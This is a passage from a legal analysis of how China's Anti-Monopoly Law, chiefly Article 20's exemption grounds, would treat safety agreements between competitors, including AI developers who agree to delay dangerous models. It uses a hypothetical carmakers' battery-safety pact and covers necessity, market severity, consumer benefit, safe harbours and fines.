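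The missing conditions also suggest that the legislature probably had in mind agreements that mainly affect buyers abroad, such as one between Chinese exporters on a minimum export price to settle a foreign dumping complaint. For such agreements, it makes sense not to ask whether Chinese consumers benefit. But much of the loss from a pact that delays AI models in China would fall on Chinese customers.

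Some safety agreements could still have a real trade purpose. If a foreign government refused to admit Chinese AI services without a common safety test, Chinese developers could agree to run that test to keep access to the market. Ground 6 might even cover a limit on training if a foreign government made that limit a condition of selling advanced chips to China. The developers would need proof of the condition, and a limit stricter than the foreign government required would be hard to justify. SAMR would also have to accept that the interest was "legitimate" (正当), which could be sensitive if it regarded the foreign demand as unfair pressure.

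An exemption under Chinese law would not protect the foreign signatories at home. American developers would still face their own competition law.

### What ground 7 would require

Ground 7 requires a provision in a law or from the State Council. "Law" (法律) here means a statute passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. The State Council's clearest instrument would be an administrative regulation, a formal rule it issues in its own name.

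Less formal State Council documents might also qualify, because ground 7 refers to what the State Council provides. That wording is broader than "laws and administrative regulations", the phrase used in the last item of the 2017 exceptions to the review of government measures. Documents that ministries issue with the State Council's consent are harder to classify. SAMR and three other departments issued one in May 2020, a notice on reviewing government measures for harm to competition. If an AI safety notice took the same form, an opponent could argue that the departments had made the rule and the State Council had merely allowed it. Developers would be safer with a document from the State Council itself.

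The document would also have to describe the agreements it permits. A court could not determine from a general call for safe AI whether competitors may delay a model together. A usable provision might allow developers, until a fixed date and after reporting to a named regulator, to agree on release thresholds for models with specified biological or cyber capabilities. No statute or State Council document appears to contain such a provision for AI safety.

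A ministry's encouragement cannot fill that gap, because ground 7 gives ministries no power to create exemptions. Support from the ministry that guides the China AI Industry Alliance would therefore not make a pact lawful. Article 5 of the AML also requires ministries to review their own rules on business activity for harm to competition. The trade association guidelines direct associations to strengthen self-discipline, but the same article forbids them to restrict competition. A State Council commission issued those guidelines, but they are written to explain how the AML applies, not to add an exemption.

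A fire-safety case in Hainan province illustrates the difference. In 2015 the provincial fire authority asked the price bureau to set standard fees for fire-safety testing. The bureau refused and left prices to the market because testing companies compete with each other. Two years later, a branch of the Hainan Fire Protection Association had 20 testing companies sign a "self-discipline" pact that adopted the fire authority's proposed fees as minimum prices. Another company joined later. Each company paid a deposit of 30,000 yuan and could lose 20,000 of it for undercutting the others.

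A State Council inspection team discovered the arrangement. In November 2020 the Hainan Administration for Market Regulation fined the association 400,000 yuan, close to the maximum of 500,000 at the time. The association contested the case at a hearing, but the decision records no exemption claim. Ground 7 would have been hopeless anyway, since the fees came from a provincial body's rejected proposal. (Whether official pressure can reduce a company's penalty is a separate question from exemption.)

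The National People's Congress could go further than an exemption and exclude AI safety work from the AML altogether. Shi Rui (2011), in *反壟斷法適用除外制度研究*, describes a long dispute among Chinese scholars over whether exclusions and exemptions differ. Shi adopts the law professor Xu Guangyao's view that an exclusion removes part of the economy from the law's scope, while an exemption releases someone from a rule that others must follow. The AML excludes joint activity by farmers and rural economic organisations in producing and selling agricultural products. AI developers have no such exclusion, so they need to bring each agreement within Article 20.

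If the State Council were willing to write a rule on dangerous models, it might prefer to impose the threshold itself. Developers would then not need an agreement to follow it, and companies that disliked it could not opt out. Ground 7 would matter more for cooperation that a regulation cannot specify in advance, such as a joint decision to delay several models for two weeks while developers investigate a newly discovered flaw.

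## Proving necessity, limited harm to competition and a benefit to consumers

An exemption claim needs more than a suitable ground in Article 20. The Supreme People's Court and SAMR have each expanded on the two further conditions, limited harm to competition and a benefit to consumers. Both also consider whether the agreement is necessary, although Article 20 does not mention necessity.

The five carmakers have agreed not to sell any car whose battery gives passengers less than 30 minutes to escape in the nail test. Suppose this ban adds 3,000 yuan to the price of the cheapest cars, and a buyer sues.

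### The court's test and the regulator's test

In court, the carmakers would have to prove the four facts listed in Article 27 of the 2024 Interpretation. In an investigation, SAMR would apply the factors in the Provisions.

| Issue | What defendants must prove in court | What SAMR must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The agreement can achieve the aim or effect | How the agreement achieves it, with what effect, and whether the agreement is the cause |
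| Necessity | The agreement is necessary for that aim or effect | Whether the agreement is a necessary condition for it |
| Competition | The agreement will not severely restrict competition in the relevant market | No factors listed, though Article 20 still requires proof |
| Consumers | Consumers can share the benefit | Whether consumers gain in price, quality, variety or similar respects |

SAMR's exemption factors are in Article 20 of the 2023 Provisions, which is separate from Article 20 of the AML. They have probably moved to a later article since. *China Specifies Safe Harbor Provision For Certain Vertical Agreements* (Goldstein, 2026) cites Articles 17 to 19 of the amended Provisions for the new safe harbour rules, whereas the earlier rules took up only Article 17. SAMR's June 2025 draft of the amendment did not change the exemption factors.

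Courts apply a stricter test of necessity than SAMR does. A defendant that fails to prove any one of the four facts in court loses the exemption, as the Guizhou vehicle-inspection stations did when they failed to prove a benefit to consumers. SAMR only has to "consider" necessity, along with causation and anything else that helps to show whether a ground applies. In principle, it could therefore exempt an agreement that has a strong effect but whose necessity is debatable, which a court could not do.

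SAMR's factors on results and necessity also apply to all seven grounds, whereas the court's four facts concern only grounds 1 to 5. Exporters relying on the foreign-trade ground would not have to prove a benefit to consumers, but SAMR would still ask whether they needed the agreement. The Beijing regulator asked for the same proof in the English-teaching franchise case, where the company relied on ground 7.

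Losing before the regulator also makes a later court case harder for the companies to defend. Once a decision finding a violation is final, a claimant can rely on the decision's basic facts without proving them, unless the companies have evidence strong enough to overturn them.

### Showing that the agreement works

The 2022 draft of the Interpretation listed necessity first. The final version starts with whether the agreement can achieve its aim, which is more logical, because an agreement can't be necessary for an aim it can't achieve.

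The word "can" (能够) helps companies whose agreement is new, since it allows evidence about the future. But under the general rules of Chinese civil procedure, a party with the burden of proof must persuade the judge that a fact is highly likely to be true, so a merely plausible forecast is not enough.

The carmakers could probably manage this. Suppose insurers have records for a million cars with low-scoring batteries and a million with high-scoring ones. If fires seriously injured 100 people in the first group last year and 50 in the second, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The carmakers would still have to show that the batteries caused the extra injuries. The cars with low-scoring batteries might also be older, or have doors that jam after a crash, and the ban on weak batteries would not prevent injuries caused by the doors.

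The 2024 Interpretation suggests some ways to separate these causes, though in its rules on damages. To work out a claimant's losses from a monopoly agreement, a court can compare figures from before, during and after the agreement, or look at a similar market or company that the agreement did not affect. The carmakers could use the same comparisons to show a benefit. Injury figures for cars from a sixth carmaker that never joined the ban would be especially useful.

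None of this works well for very rare disasters. Suppose AI developers agree to withhold a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Ten people a year try to make one, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.2% chance with it. The yearly risk of an attack is then about 1% if none has the model and 2% if they all do. Halving that risk would be a great benefit, but one that is very hard to detect. The chance of five years without an attack is about 95% with the agreement and 90% without it, so a judge could infer very little about the agreement's effect from five such years.

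On these figures, the agreement probably didn't prevent an attack, so the developers should try to prove that it lowered the risk of one. It can be highly likely that the agreement lowered the risk even when an attack was unlikely. No published Chinese exemption ruling has decided whether a lower risk is enough, but Article 27 requires only that the agreement can achieve the relevant "aim or effect", and reducing a risk is an aim.

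An opponent could still dispute every number. A controlled trial might show how much the model helps volunteers in a laboratory, but the results may not hold for terrorists. The number of attempts would have to come from police or intelligence records that the developers may never see. If half of the would-be attackers could get a similar model from abroad, the agreement would lower the risk only from 2% to 1.5%.

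Much would therefore depend on experts. Each side can ask to bring one or two specialists to the hearing, and can ask the court to commission a market survey or economic analysis. The parties may choose the analyst together, and the court chooses if they cannot agree. Companies can also commission their own study, but the court must reject it if it lacks reliable data or methods, or if the other side has evidence or arguments strong enough to rebut it. The developers' own forecast of a rare disaster would be easy to attack on data and method. They would do better to ask for a jointly chosen analyst and give that person their test results.

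The developers could also measure something more common than the disaster, such as the flaws that only shared testing finds. A judge can count these flaws, and the developers then have to prove only that such flaws sometimes lead to harm.

### What makes an agreement necessary

Neither test defines necessity. SAMR's term, 必要条件, is also the term in logic for a condition without which something cannot happen. If SAMR read the term that literally, almost no agreement would pass, because the state could usually achieve the same result by passing a law. The Court's phrase, 所必需, is closer to the everyday "needed for". The intellectual property guidelines are more practical than either, since they compare an agreement with the companies' other reasonable options.

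Lawyers call such an option a less restrictive alternative: a realistic way to achieve the same aim with less harm to competition. The carmakers have several:

- each company could improve its own batteries, without any agreement
- they could publish the test scores and let buyers decide
- they could put a common label on cars that score at least 30 minutes
- they could ban low-scoring batteries only in taxis, whose passengers cannot choose the battery
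- they could adopt the full ban for two years and then review it

An alternative should count only if it would work about as well as the ban. If a label would prevent ten injuries a year and the ban would prevent fifty, the label does not achieve the same result. But a judge may decide that preventing the last few injuries does not justify removing a cheap car from the market, even though neither official test mentions proportionality.

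The necessity test depends heavily on how the companies describe their aim. If the carmakers say they want "no car below 30 minutes on sale", only a ban can achieve that, and the test becomes meaningless. A court should instead test necessity against the rule's purpose, which is to have fewer people hurt in battery fires. Developers would make the same mistake if they defined their aim as "delaying powerful models".

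The most important option is acting alone, because it would make the agreement unnecessary. The carmakers would answer that any company adding 3,000 yuan to its prices would lose customers to the other four. This is a good argument for an agreement if it is true, and their sales records could show whether it is. If one of them had already switched to safer batteries and kept its customers, the others could presumably have done the same.

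Companies that want to fix prices also claim that none of them can afford to be the first to improve quality, and the court in the Nanjing concrete case rejected a similar argument. The carmakers have a stronger case because they agreed on safety itself and remained free to set their own prices.

A safety purpose does not relax the test. The 2024 Interpretation allows dominant companies to defend certain conduct, such as making customers buy two products together, as "necessary to meet product safety requirements" (为满足商品安全要求所必需). That rule covers abuse of dominance, so the carmakers could not rely on it directly. But it shows that the Court accepts safety as a legitimate reason for restricting competition, subject to the same necessity requirement.

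### Whether every restriction has to be necessary

Suppose the carmakers' agreement also sets a common surcharge of 2,000 yuan to help pay for the better batteries. The ban might be necessary for safety, but the surcharge is not, since each company could decide for itself how to recover the cost.

As worded, Article 27 requires the agreement as a whole to be necessary (被诉垄断协议……所必需). SAMR's factors also refer to the agreement, not to its individual terms. That leaves two possible results for the carmakers, and neither is sensible. If the court finds the agreement necessary overall, the surcharge survives with it. If the court finds that an agreement containing a pointless surcharge can't be necessary, the useful ban fails too.

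Assessing each restriction in the agreement separately avoids both results, and Jiang proposed this for joint operations. The Interpretation's rules on void contracts give this approach some support, because they let a court strike out some terms and keep others. It would be odd to examine terms separately when deciding which are void but not which are exempt.

No published ruling has settled this. The Luqiao driving schools lost both their agreements in full, but they hadn't proved any of the conditions, so the case is not much help. The carmakers should write down a separate reason for each restriction and drop any they can't justify.

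A ban that is necessary now may not stay necessary. If a new battery that never burns becomes standard in three years, the ban will no longer protect anyone. Under the Provisions, SAMR must investigate an agreement it has exempted if a major change means the agreement no longer qualifies. A review date would help the carmakers show that they had considered how long the ban would be needed, especially if it ended automatically unless they found new evidence for it.

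The best evidence of necessity usually dates from before the agreement. Minutes showing that the carmakers tried the label for a year and buyers ignored it would be far more convincing than an economist's report written after the buyer sued.

### How severe is "severe"

The condition that harm to competition be limited seems contradictory at first, because only agreements that restrict competition need an exemption. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026), in *中国反垄断法发展动态*, describes the five listed types of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves, without proof of any effect. If a limit on output is harmful enough to be illegal without such proof, it is hard to see how the harm could also be limited enough for an exemption.

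Article 20 releases companies from the whole of Article 17, including the listed types of agreement, so the legislature must have thought that some of those types could qualify for exemption. It therefore makes more sense to judge severity by an agreement's effect on the actual market than to treat the listed types as always severe. The claimant can win the first stage by showing what the companies agreed, and the companies can then present evidence at the exemption stage that the agreement had little effect.

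Much of the evidence from the Shenzhen pest control case would today fit better under the severity condition. The association had a modest market share, and there were similar associations in the city. Cheng reports that the Guangdong court also found that the agreement had not severely distorted the price mechanism, because prices could still vary a good deal above the minimum. The customer lost that case for lack of evidence, but under Article 27 a lack of evidence would count against the association.

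The same reversal applies to defining the market. A claimant doesn't have to do this for a listed type of agreement, but in practice the defendants do, because they can't show how their agreement affects a market without defining that market.

How the court defines the market could decide the case. The five carmakers might sell 20% of all cars, 45% of electric cars and 80% of electric cars under 100,000 yuan. Under the 2024 Interpretation, courts should look mainly at which products buyers regard as close substitutes. A court can imagine that a single company controlled all the cheap electric cars and ask whether buyers would switch to other cars if prices rose. Where companies compete mainly on quality or innovation, it can ask whether buyers would switch if quality fell. The quality test would suit products that people use for free, including many AI models.

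Neither the AML, the Provisions nor the Interpretation gives a market share at which a restriction becomes severe. The nearest official figures are in SAMR's 2024 guidelines on mergers between competitors, which Slaughter and May summarise:

| Combined share | SAMR's usual view of a merger |
|---|---|
| Under 15% | Presumed not to restrict competition |
| 15–25% | Generally considered not to restrict competition |
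| 25–35% | Receives close attention |
| 35–50% | Likely to restrict competition |
| Over 50% | Presumed to restrict competition |

These figures are most useful to companies with small shares. If SAMR would not expect a full merger of two companies with 12% of the market to harm competition at all, a narrower agreement between them is unlikely to harm it severely. The comparison is weaker for companies with large shares, because a merger permanently ends all competition between them, whereas the carmakers would still compete on price, range and design. The test in the guidelines is also whether a merger restricts competition, not whether it does so severely. A 60% share would therefore weaken the carmakers' claim, but should not by itself defeat it.

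In *Qihoo v Tencent* (2014), the Supreme People's Court found that Tencent was not dominant in instant messaging even though it had more than 80% of the market. Tencent could not control prices or other terms, it had strong competitors, new companies could enter fairly easily, and the market was changing fast. The case was about abuse of dominance, but all four points are also relevant to how severely an agreement restricts competition. Technology companies with a large combined share would cite it.

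They would have to be careful, though, since rapid innovation was part of the reason Tencent's market share mattered so little. If competitors agree to slow innovation, they weaken the force that would otherwise constrain them. The carmakers have less of this problem, because the ban gives all of them a reason to develop better batteries.

Competition from firms outside an agreement matters only if those firms can win customers. A Beijing court may have overestimated their ability to do so in a 2004 case, decided under a different law before the AML existed. The city's telephone directory service had agreed to send every caller who asked for a locksmith without naming one to a hotline shared by a group of locksmiths. Two firms outside the arrangement lost a lot of business. The court found no restriction of competition because callers could still ask for those firms by name, the firms could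 have applied to join the hotline, and locksmiths had other ways to find customers. Cheng points out that the court overlooked the business the two firms had lost, and could have checked how many callers named a locksmith. A carmaker outside the ban might also struggle to win customers if the five members bought up all the good batteries.

Buyers can also limit the harm by looking for a better deal, but not all of them have a reason to. In a 2013 case about surgical sutures, the Shanghai High People's Court found competition weak partly because sutures are a tiny part of the cost of an operation and hospitals pass that cost on to patients. Someone buying a car with their own money is likely to compare prices much more carefully.

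Almost anyone would call the harm to competition severe in the case of two drug distributors that the authorities punished in 2011. Each signed an exclusive contract with one of the only two Chinese manufacturers of an ingredient in a common blood-pressure medicine. They then raised the ingredient's price from 200–300 yuan to 1,350 yuan a kilogram. Several drug makers stopped production, and the medicine ran short. There was no outside supply and no time for a new manufacturer to enter the market.

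The length of a restriction also matters, relative to the life of the product. A six-month delay is short for a bridge but long for a phone that will be out of date in a year. The carmakers' ban has no end date, so its narrow scope matters more.

The carmakers' evidence on how severely the agreement restricts competition could include market shares under several market definitions, the number of models still on sale, prices before and after the ban, and the sales of carmakers that did not join. The last figure may weaken their case whether it is high or low. If outsiders are selling plenty of cars with dangerous batteries, competition is healthy but the ban is achieving little, whereas if nobody else sells them, the ban is working but the restriction looks more severe.

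### Who counts as a consumer

The AML does not define "consumer" (消费者). China's consumer protection law covers people who buy or use goods and services for everyday life. If a court borrowed that definition, a family that bought one of the cars and a passenger would both count as consumers, but a taxi company and a pedestrian would not.

Excluding businesses from the definition of consumers would cause problems in markets where most customers are businesses. A group of steelmakers could not benefit consumers directly, since people don't buy sheet steel for everyday use. The steelmakers could argue that the benefit reaches people who buy cars made with their steel, but they would have to trace it through several companies. Counting business customers as consumers, as Han and colleagues suggested, would avoid this problem, but the Provisions do not settle whether they count.

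It is even less clear whether a benefit to the public counts as a benefit to consumers. Article 20, like Article 1 of the AML, mentions the public interest and consumers separately, the first in ground 4 and the second in its second paragraph. The natural conclusion is that a public benefit satisfies ground 4 but not the consumer condition. The legislature would not have needed to require both if it had thought that every public benefit was also a consumer benefit.

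The carmakers could reply that this makes ground 4 too narrow, because flood relief and river cleaning mainly help people because of where they live, not because they bought anything. They could also say that consumers are members of the public, so a car buyer who uses the same underground car park as other people shares in the reduced risk of fire. The second argument is better because it fits the wording of the condition, which requires only that consumers share in the benefit.

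### When a safer product costs more

Making a product safer for its user fairly clearly improves its quality, and this is as true of cars as of the safer drugs in the pharmaceutical guidelines. Product safety overlaps so much with protecting consumers' interests that an opponent would probably gain little by pointing out that the Court lists them separately in its rules on dominant companies.

A lower risk to other people is harder to describe as better quality. A battery that burns its owner is a bad battery, but a chemistry kit that also helps a criminal make explosives is no worse for the student who bought it. An AI model that could help with a biological attack is more like the chemistry kit, because most of its users would notice only the loss if it were withdrawn. The developers therefore could not simply call a lower risk of attack an improvement in quality, but SAMR could recognise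 it as another kind of benefit because its list of gains ends with "etc." (等).

The carmakers must also address the 3,000 yuan that buyers pay for the extra safety. Article 20 requires that consumers share in the benefit, but does not say whether they must be better off overall. On a generous reading, buyers need only receive some of the extra safety, whatever they pay for it. On a stricter reading, the safety must be worth at least 3,000 yuan to them. The stricter reading seems more likely to persuade a judge, since almost any cartel could satisfy the generous one by giving its customers a small improvement and charging them far more for it.

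Suppose surveys and insurance data suggest that the extra safety is worth 5,000 yuan to a typical buyer. The buyer gains 2,000 yuan overall, and the carmakers should satisfy either reading. If the extra safety is instead worth only 1,000 yuan to the buyer, but another 4,000 yuan to neighbours whose cars and homes might catch fire, society still gains 2,000 yuan but the buyer loses 2,000. The carmakers would then need a court to accept the generous reading or count the neighbours' benefit.

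An average can also hide the consumers who lose most. Buyers who knowingly chose a cheap battery lose the option they preferred, while those who always chose safe batteries gain little from the ban for their own cars. The ban mainly helps buyers who could not tell the difference, and a label might have helped them just as much. The evidence that consumers benefit therefore has to be consistent with the evidence that the ban is necessary.

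European Union law deals with this problem in more detail. Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also exempts agreements that bring benefits, but it requires a "fair share" for consumers and expressly applies the necessity test to each restriction. It also rules out agreements that would let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products, which sounds like a more lenient limit than "severely restrict". Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, consumers may benefit from a sustainability agreement by using a better product, by knowing that their purchase helps others (if they would pay more for that), or as members of a wider group that benefits. In the last case, the group must largely overlap with the buyers or include them, and the buyers' own part of the benefit must make up for the harm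 they suffer. One of the Commission's examples is drivers who pay for cleaner fuel and also breathe the cleaner air. Europeans who buy cotton clothes would not benefit in this way, because they do not live where less polluting farming would improve the land and water. Chinese courts and regulators do not have to follow any of this, and Article 20 does not contain the word "fair" or a rule about overlapping groups.

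The Commission's approach would help the carmakers only if enough of the benefit to neighbours went to the carmakers' own customers. It might if most of the people in the car park had bought one of the restricted cars. This would be harder to show for a product that only a few companies use but whose failure could harm a whole city.

The carmakers can make their case easier to prove by changing the agreement. They could agree not to discuss prices, so that competition would reduce the extra 3,000 yuan as better batteries became cheaper to make. They could ask an independent body to publish prices, fires and injuries every six months. They could also let owners of older cars replace dangerous batteries at cost, which would give consumers a measurable benefit even if the ban never prevented a fire. Companies that withhold a free product have fewer options, because they cannot offer a lower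 price in return. They could provide a safer version sooner, or give vetted researchers and hospitals access to the product, so that at least some of its users lost less.

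## No safe harbour and no advance approval for competitors

Even with excellent evidence, the carmakers could not get an official exemption before signing their agreement. Companies have to judge for themselves whether Article 20 applies, and SAMR or a court reviews that judgment only in an investigation or lawsuit. Suppliers and customers can reduce the uncertainty by comparing their market shares with published limits, but competitors mostly can't.

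### The safe harbour for suppliers and customers

The AML has provided for a safe harbour for vertical agreements since 2022, but SAMR's limits took effect only on 1 February 2026. SAMR's explanation, which the broker Webull reposted in translation, gives two sets of limits:

- An agreement that fixes resale prices or sets a minimum qualifies if the company has less than 5% of the relevant market and sales of the products covered are below 100 million yuan.
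- Any other vertical agreement qualifies if the company has less than 15% of the relevant market, whatever its sales.

The supplier and the customer must both stay below the limits in every year of the agreement, according to Jones Day's *China's Safe Harbor for Vertical Monopoly Agreements Finally Lands*. If a supplier has several customers in the same market, their combined share counts. Suppose an AI developer with a 10% share sells its models through five cloud companies and forbids them to supply anyone whose identity they have not checked. If each cloud company has 4% of the same market, their combined share of 20% puts the agreements outside the safe harbour.

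Even after companies prove that their market shares qualify for the safe harbour, SAMR or a claimant can still remove that protection by proving that the agreement harms competition.

Two rival developers with 3% of the market each would get no such protection if they agreed to run the same identity checks. They might well persuade a court that the agreement does not restrict competition, but they could not rely on their small market shares alone. A developer that sells through a cloud company with its own AI models should also be careful, because the two may be competitors as well as supplier and customer.

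The 2021 draft amendment to the AML would have given all monopoly agreements a safe harbour unless there was evidence that they restricted competition. The final version limited the safe harbour to vertical agreements. Jiao Haitao, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, traces this history in *垄断协议“安全港”制度的性质定位与规范修复* (2023).

### The exception for intellectual property

Competitors have one narrow safe harbour, in Article 13 of the 2019 intellectual property guidelines. If their agreement involves intellectual property and their combined market share is no more than 20%, regulators will not usually treat it as a monopoly agreement unless there is evidence that it restricts competition.

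As Jiao quotes it, the article refers only to the catch-all provisions for agreements between competitors and for vertical agreements, so the exception does not cover the five listed types. Two small developers could therefore use the exception if they licensed a patented safety tool to each other, but not if they also agreed to delay their next models.

When market-share figures are hard to obtain or misleading, companies can also qualify if other companies independently control at least four substitute technologies and offer them at reasonable cost. This could suit AI safety tools, which may be too new for anyone to have measured their market.

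The exception probably still stands, although the AML now has a safe harbour only for vertical agreements. According to Jiao, SAMR's 2023 rules on abuse of intellectual property refer companies to the guidelines for the detailed limits. SAMR's 2024 patent guidelines also cite those guidelines as a source. The law firm HSF Kramer treated the safe harbour in the cited guidelines as current after the 2026 limits took effect, though it discussed only the part on vertical agreements.

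The amended Provisions give priority to special safe harbour rules for particular industries, fields or types of agreement. CMS doubts whether this covers the guidelines, because the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission, not SAMR, issued them. Even if it does, the priority rule may not help competitors, because in SAMR's June 2025 draft it covered only special rules made under the AML's vertical safe harbour.

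Competitors can still argue that the exception doesn't need support from Article 18. SAMR decides which unlisted agreements fall under the catch-all, so it can presumably announce that it will usually leave small ones alone. But a court hearing a customer's claim would not have to follow that policy, and Jiao thinks the guidelines may be revised to match the narrower law.

### Should competitors have a wider safe harbour?

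Jiao argues that Chinese rule-makers confused two European ideas. The first is a rule for minor agreements, which regulators leave alone because the companies are too small to do much harm. For competitors, the limit is a combined market share of 10%. The second is a presumed exemption for agreements that restrict competition but whose benefits usually outweigh the harm. It covers joint research by competitors with a combined share of up to 25%, and specialisation agreements up to 20%. Research has the higher limit because its benefits are clearer.

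The AML's safe harbour follows the rule for minor agreements. SAMR's 2025 drafting note describes it as a presumption that restrictions imposed by small companies do not harm competition. The automobile guidelines use a presumed exemption instead. Jiao thinks the intellectual property guidelines combine the legal effect of the minor-agreement rule with the higher limits of a presumed exemption. Jiao considers the 20% limit too generous for a rule under which an agreement does not count as a monopoly agreement.

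Jiao would give competitors both forms of protection. A small group of companies usually can't raise prices for long, because customers can go elsewhere, and regulators with few staff should spend their time on more important cases. Jiao notes that successful exemption claims have been extremely rare, and suggests letting SAMR write presumed exemptions for particular kinds of agreement between competitors. These would encourage useful projects that companies now avoid because they can't predict how the law would treat them.

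One objection is that Article 16 defines a monopoly agreement by whether it restricts competition, not by how much. Jiao replies that competition regulators everywhere ignore trivial harm, but accepts that companies often struggle to calculate their market shares. This would be especially hard for AI models that anyone can download free, since a developer might have a large share of users and almost no sales. Hong Kong's law uses turnover instead, and generally exempts agreements between companies with a combined turnover of up to HK$200 million, unless the agreements involve serious anticompetitive conduct.

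The strongest objection is that agreements between competitors tend to do more harm and less good than vertical ones. Jiao therefore excludes "hardcore" restrictions, such as price fixing, output limits and market division, from both forms of protection. Such a reform could help small laboratories that do research together, but probably not the largest developers, because their combined market share would exceed any likely limit.

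In 2014 the European Commission explained that a restriction might not count as hardcore if it was objectively necessary for a legitimate aim such as health or safety. Jiao gives the example of manufacturers that agree to phase out energy-hungry products, and so to close production lines, to meet a legal duty to protect the environment. AI developers who chose their own danger threshold would have no comparable legal duty. Jiao proposes bringing this exception into Chinese law only for resale-price agreements.

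### Signing first and finding out later

The Provisions have no procedure for approving an agreement in advance. SAMR considers exemption only for an agreement it is already investigating. It can open a case if it has preliminary evidence of a monopoly agreement and the time limit for penalties has not passed.

A competitor or customer can prompt an investigation. If someone submits a written complaint with facts and evidence, the regulator must make the necessary inquiries. The Provisions also list companies' own reports as a source of cases, so developers who sent SAMR their safety pact hoping for approval might prompt an investigation into themselves.

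If SAMR accepts the competitors' exemption claim, it must end the investigation and issue a written decision that describes the agreement and explains why Article 20 applies. A provincial regulator must report to SAMR before making such a decision. This decision is the closest competitors can get to official approval, and it comes only after they have made the agreement and been investigated for it.

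Even after exempting the carmakers' ban on fire-prone batteries, SAMR would have to investigate again if a major change meant that the ban no longer qualified. Fining the carmakers for the years before the change would be unfair, but the Provisions do not expressly rule it out.

The Provisions do not prevent a customer from suing over an agreement that SAMR has exempted. The carmakers would show the court SAMR's reasons, but they might have to prove their case again. Courts found monopolistic conduct in 27 cases in 2025, and prosecutors handled 31 antitrust cases that year, according to a March 2026 newsletter from the law firm Lifang.

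Companies planning a large merger are in a better position because SAMR reviews the merger before they complete it. In December 2026 SAMR announced plans to improve its guidance for companies before they file and to create a fast track for industries such as chips and robotics, China News Service reported. The report mentions general compliance support for businesses, but no advance review of agreements between competitors. Two AI developers could therefore get SAMR's decision in advance on a merger that ended all competition between them, but not on an agreement about a safety test.

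### Consultation, guidance and reminders

SAMR invited exemption requests in its 2020 pandemic notice, but it has not made that offer permanent. Developers can still ask officials for an informal opinion. A favourable reply might lower the risk of an investigation, but it would not be a decision under Article 20 and would not bind a court.

In September 2015, Shanghai's pricing bureau tried to give companies more detailed guidance by issuing trial opinions, valid for two years, on exemptions for small and medium-sized businesses. According to CMS, the opinions applied only to agreements that raised a price-related concern, affected a market in Shanghai and had at least one party registered in the city's free-trade zone.

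The opinions explained how to meet the two further conditions. Companies could show that a restriction was not severe by proving that it went no further than necessary, that they could still compete on a substantial part of the products, or that their market shares were fairly low. Consumers could benefit from a lower price for the same quality, better quality at the same price, or greater convenience. The carmakers' safer but more expensive cars would not clearly fit any of these examples, although the list left room for other benefits. The opinions have expired, but they show that a regulator can clarify Article 20 without changing the law.

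Most official advice under the AML consists of warnings. Chinese regulators sent 2,951 reminder letters in 2025, Lifang reports, compared with 22 monopoly cases concluded that year. SAMR can also call in a company's head, point out a suspected monopoly agreement and ask for improvements. The company must then submit a written plan with deadlines. If an AI safety pact worried SAMR, it might well contact the developers this way before opening any formal case.

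Competitors probably couldn't challenge an ordinary reminder of their antitrust duties in court. A provincial cement association tried to challenge a compliance document issued after a cement-cartel case, and the dispute over SAMR's handling of its complaint reached the Supreme People's Court. The Court held that guidance repeating existing legal duties does not become binding just because it uses mandatory wording, according to MLex's *China's top court clarifies legal status of antitrust administrative guidance* (2026). In September 2026 the Court listed the dispute among its typical antitrust cases, under a heading that classifies reminders of antitrust duties as administrative guidance.

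Wang Xianlin, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes in a commentary on the Court's website that guidance becomes a reviewable order if it creates, changes or removes specific rights or duties, limits the recipient's freedom to choose, or is compulsory in practice. A letter telling developers to obey Article 17 would be guidance, but one requiring them to end a particular pact by a set date would probably be an order they could challenge.

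Developers looking for certainty can't use a general warning to get a court ruling on their pact. A general letter of encouragement presumably would not give them a right to carry out the pact either, though the court in the cement case did not decide that.

### What a mistake could cost

Suppose an AI developer had sales of 10 billion yuan last year and wrongly believed that its pact was exempt. Under the Provisions, it would face these fines:

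| Situation | Fine for the company |
|---|---|
| It signed the pact but did not carry it out | Up to 3 million yuan |
| It carried out the pact | 100 million to 1 billion yuan |
| It carried out the pact, and the case is exceptionally serious | 200 million to 5 billion yuan |

The last row multiplies the ordinary range by two to five. SAMR can do this only if the violation is exceptionally serious, its impact exceptionally bad and its consequences exceptionally grave. An early draft of Shaanxi province's compliance guide for building-materials companies stated this maximum as 50% of total sales. SAMR would be unlikely to apply this multiplier to a pact made openly for safety reasons, but even the minimum for an ordinary violation would be high by Chinese standards, because penalties in 2025 averaged only about 30 million yuan per concluded case.

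Whether developers have carried out a safety pact or only signed it could change their fines by hundreds of millions of yuan, but it might be hard to tell which they have done. If they agree not to release models above a danger threshold and nobody has built such a model yet, they could say that they have not carried out the pact. SAMR might reply that they began to carry it out when they cancelled plans to build one.

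The fine also depends on which sales count. If only 2 billion of the developer's 10 billion yuan in sales came from AI models, a 1% fine would be 100 million yuan on all its sales but 20 million on AI sales alone. The Provisions refer only to the previous year's "sales". Wang Xianlin explains that in a 2026 typical case about a concrete cartel, the court refused to exclude individual sales whose prices the cartel might not have affected. The developer therefore could not expect to exclude particular AI contracts, but the court's reasoning does not settle whether sales from its unrelated businesses count.

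SAMR would also confiscate any unlawful gains. These might be small if the pact only delayed products, but larger if it let developers keep charging high prices for old models. SAMR plans new rules on calculating unlawful gains and choosing penalties, and guidelines on when individuals are liable, according to the *Beijing News*. As worded, the Provisions also allow SAMR to multiply the personal fines on executives, which would raise the maximum from 1 million yuan to 5 million.

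A developer that regrets joining can reduce its fine by reporting the agreement and providing important evidence. SAMR can waive the fine for the first company to apply or cut it by at least 80%. It can cut the second applicant's fine by 30–50% and the third's by 20–30%. A company that played a leading part in making the agreement cannot have its fine waived completely.

These reductions give each signatory a reason to report before the others do. But the evidence must be new to SAMR and play a key role in opening or proving the case. Publishing the whole pact would help the developers show that they acted for safety, though it may leave them with no evidence that qualifies for a reduction.

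Customers can also claim damages. If 50 customers each proved that the pact had cost them 2 million yuan, damages would total 100 million yuan, as much as the minimum fine for carrying out the pact. In another concrete-cartel case, the court presumed that the victims had suffered a loss and made the amount easier to prove, according to 环球网's *最高人民法院发布2025年人民法院反垄断典型案例* (2025). Customers of AI developers would probably find the amount harder to prove, because they would have to estimate what a model they never received would have been worth to them.

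The contract would normally be void, so a developer that had paused its work could not recover the promised compensation, just as the closed inspection station in Guizhou could not.

### Ending a case with commitments

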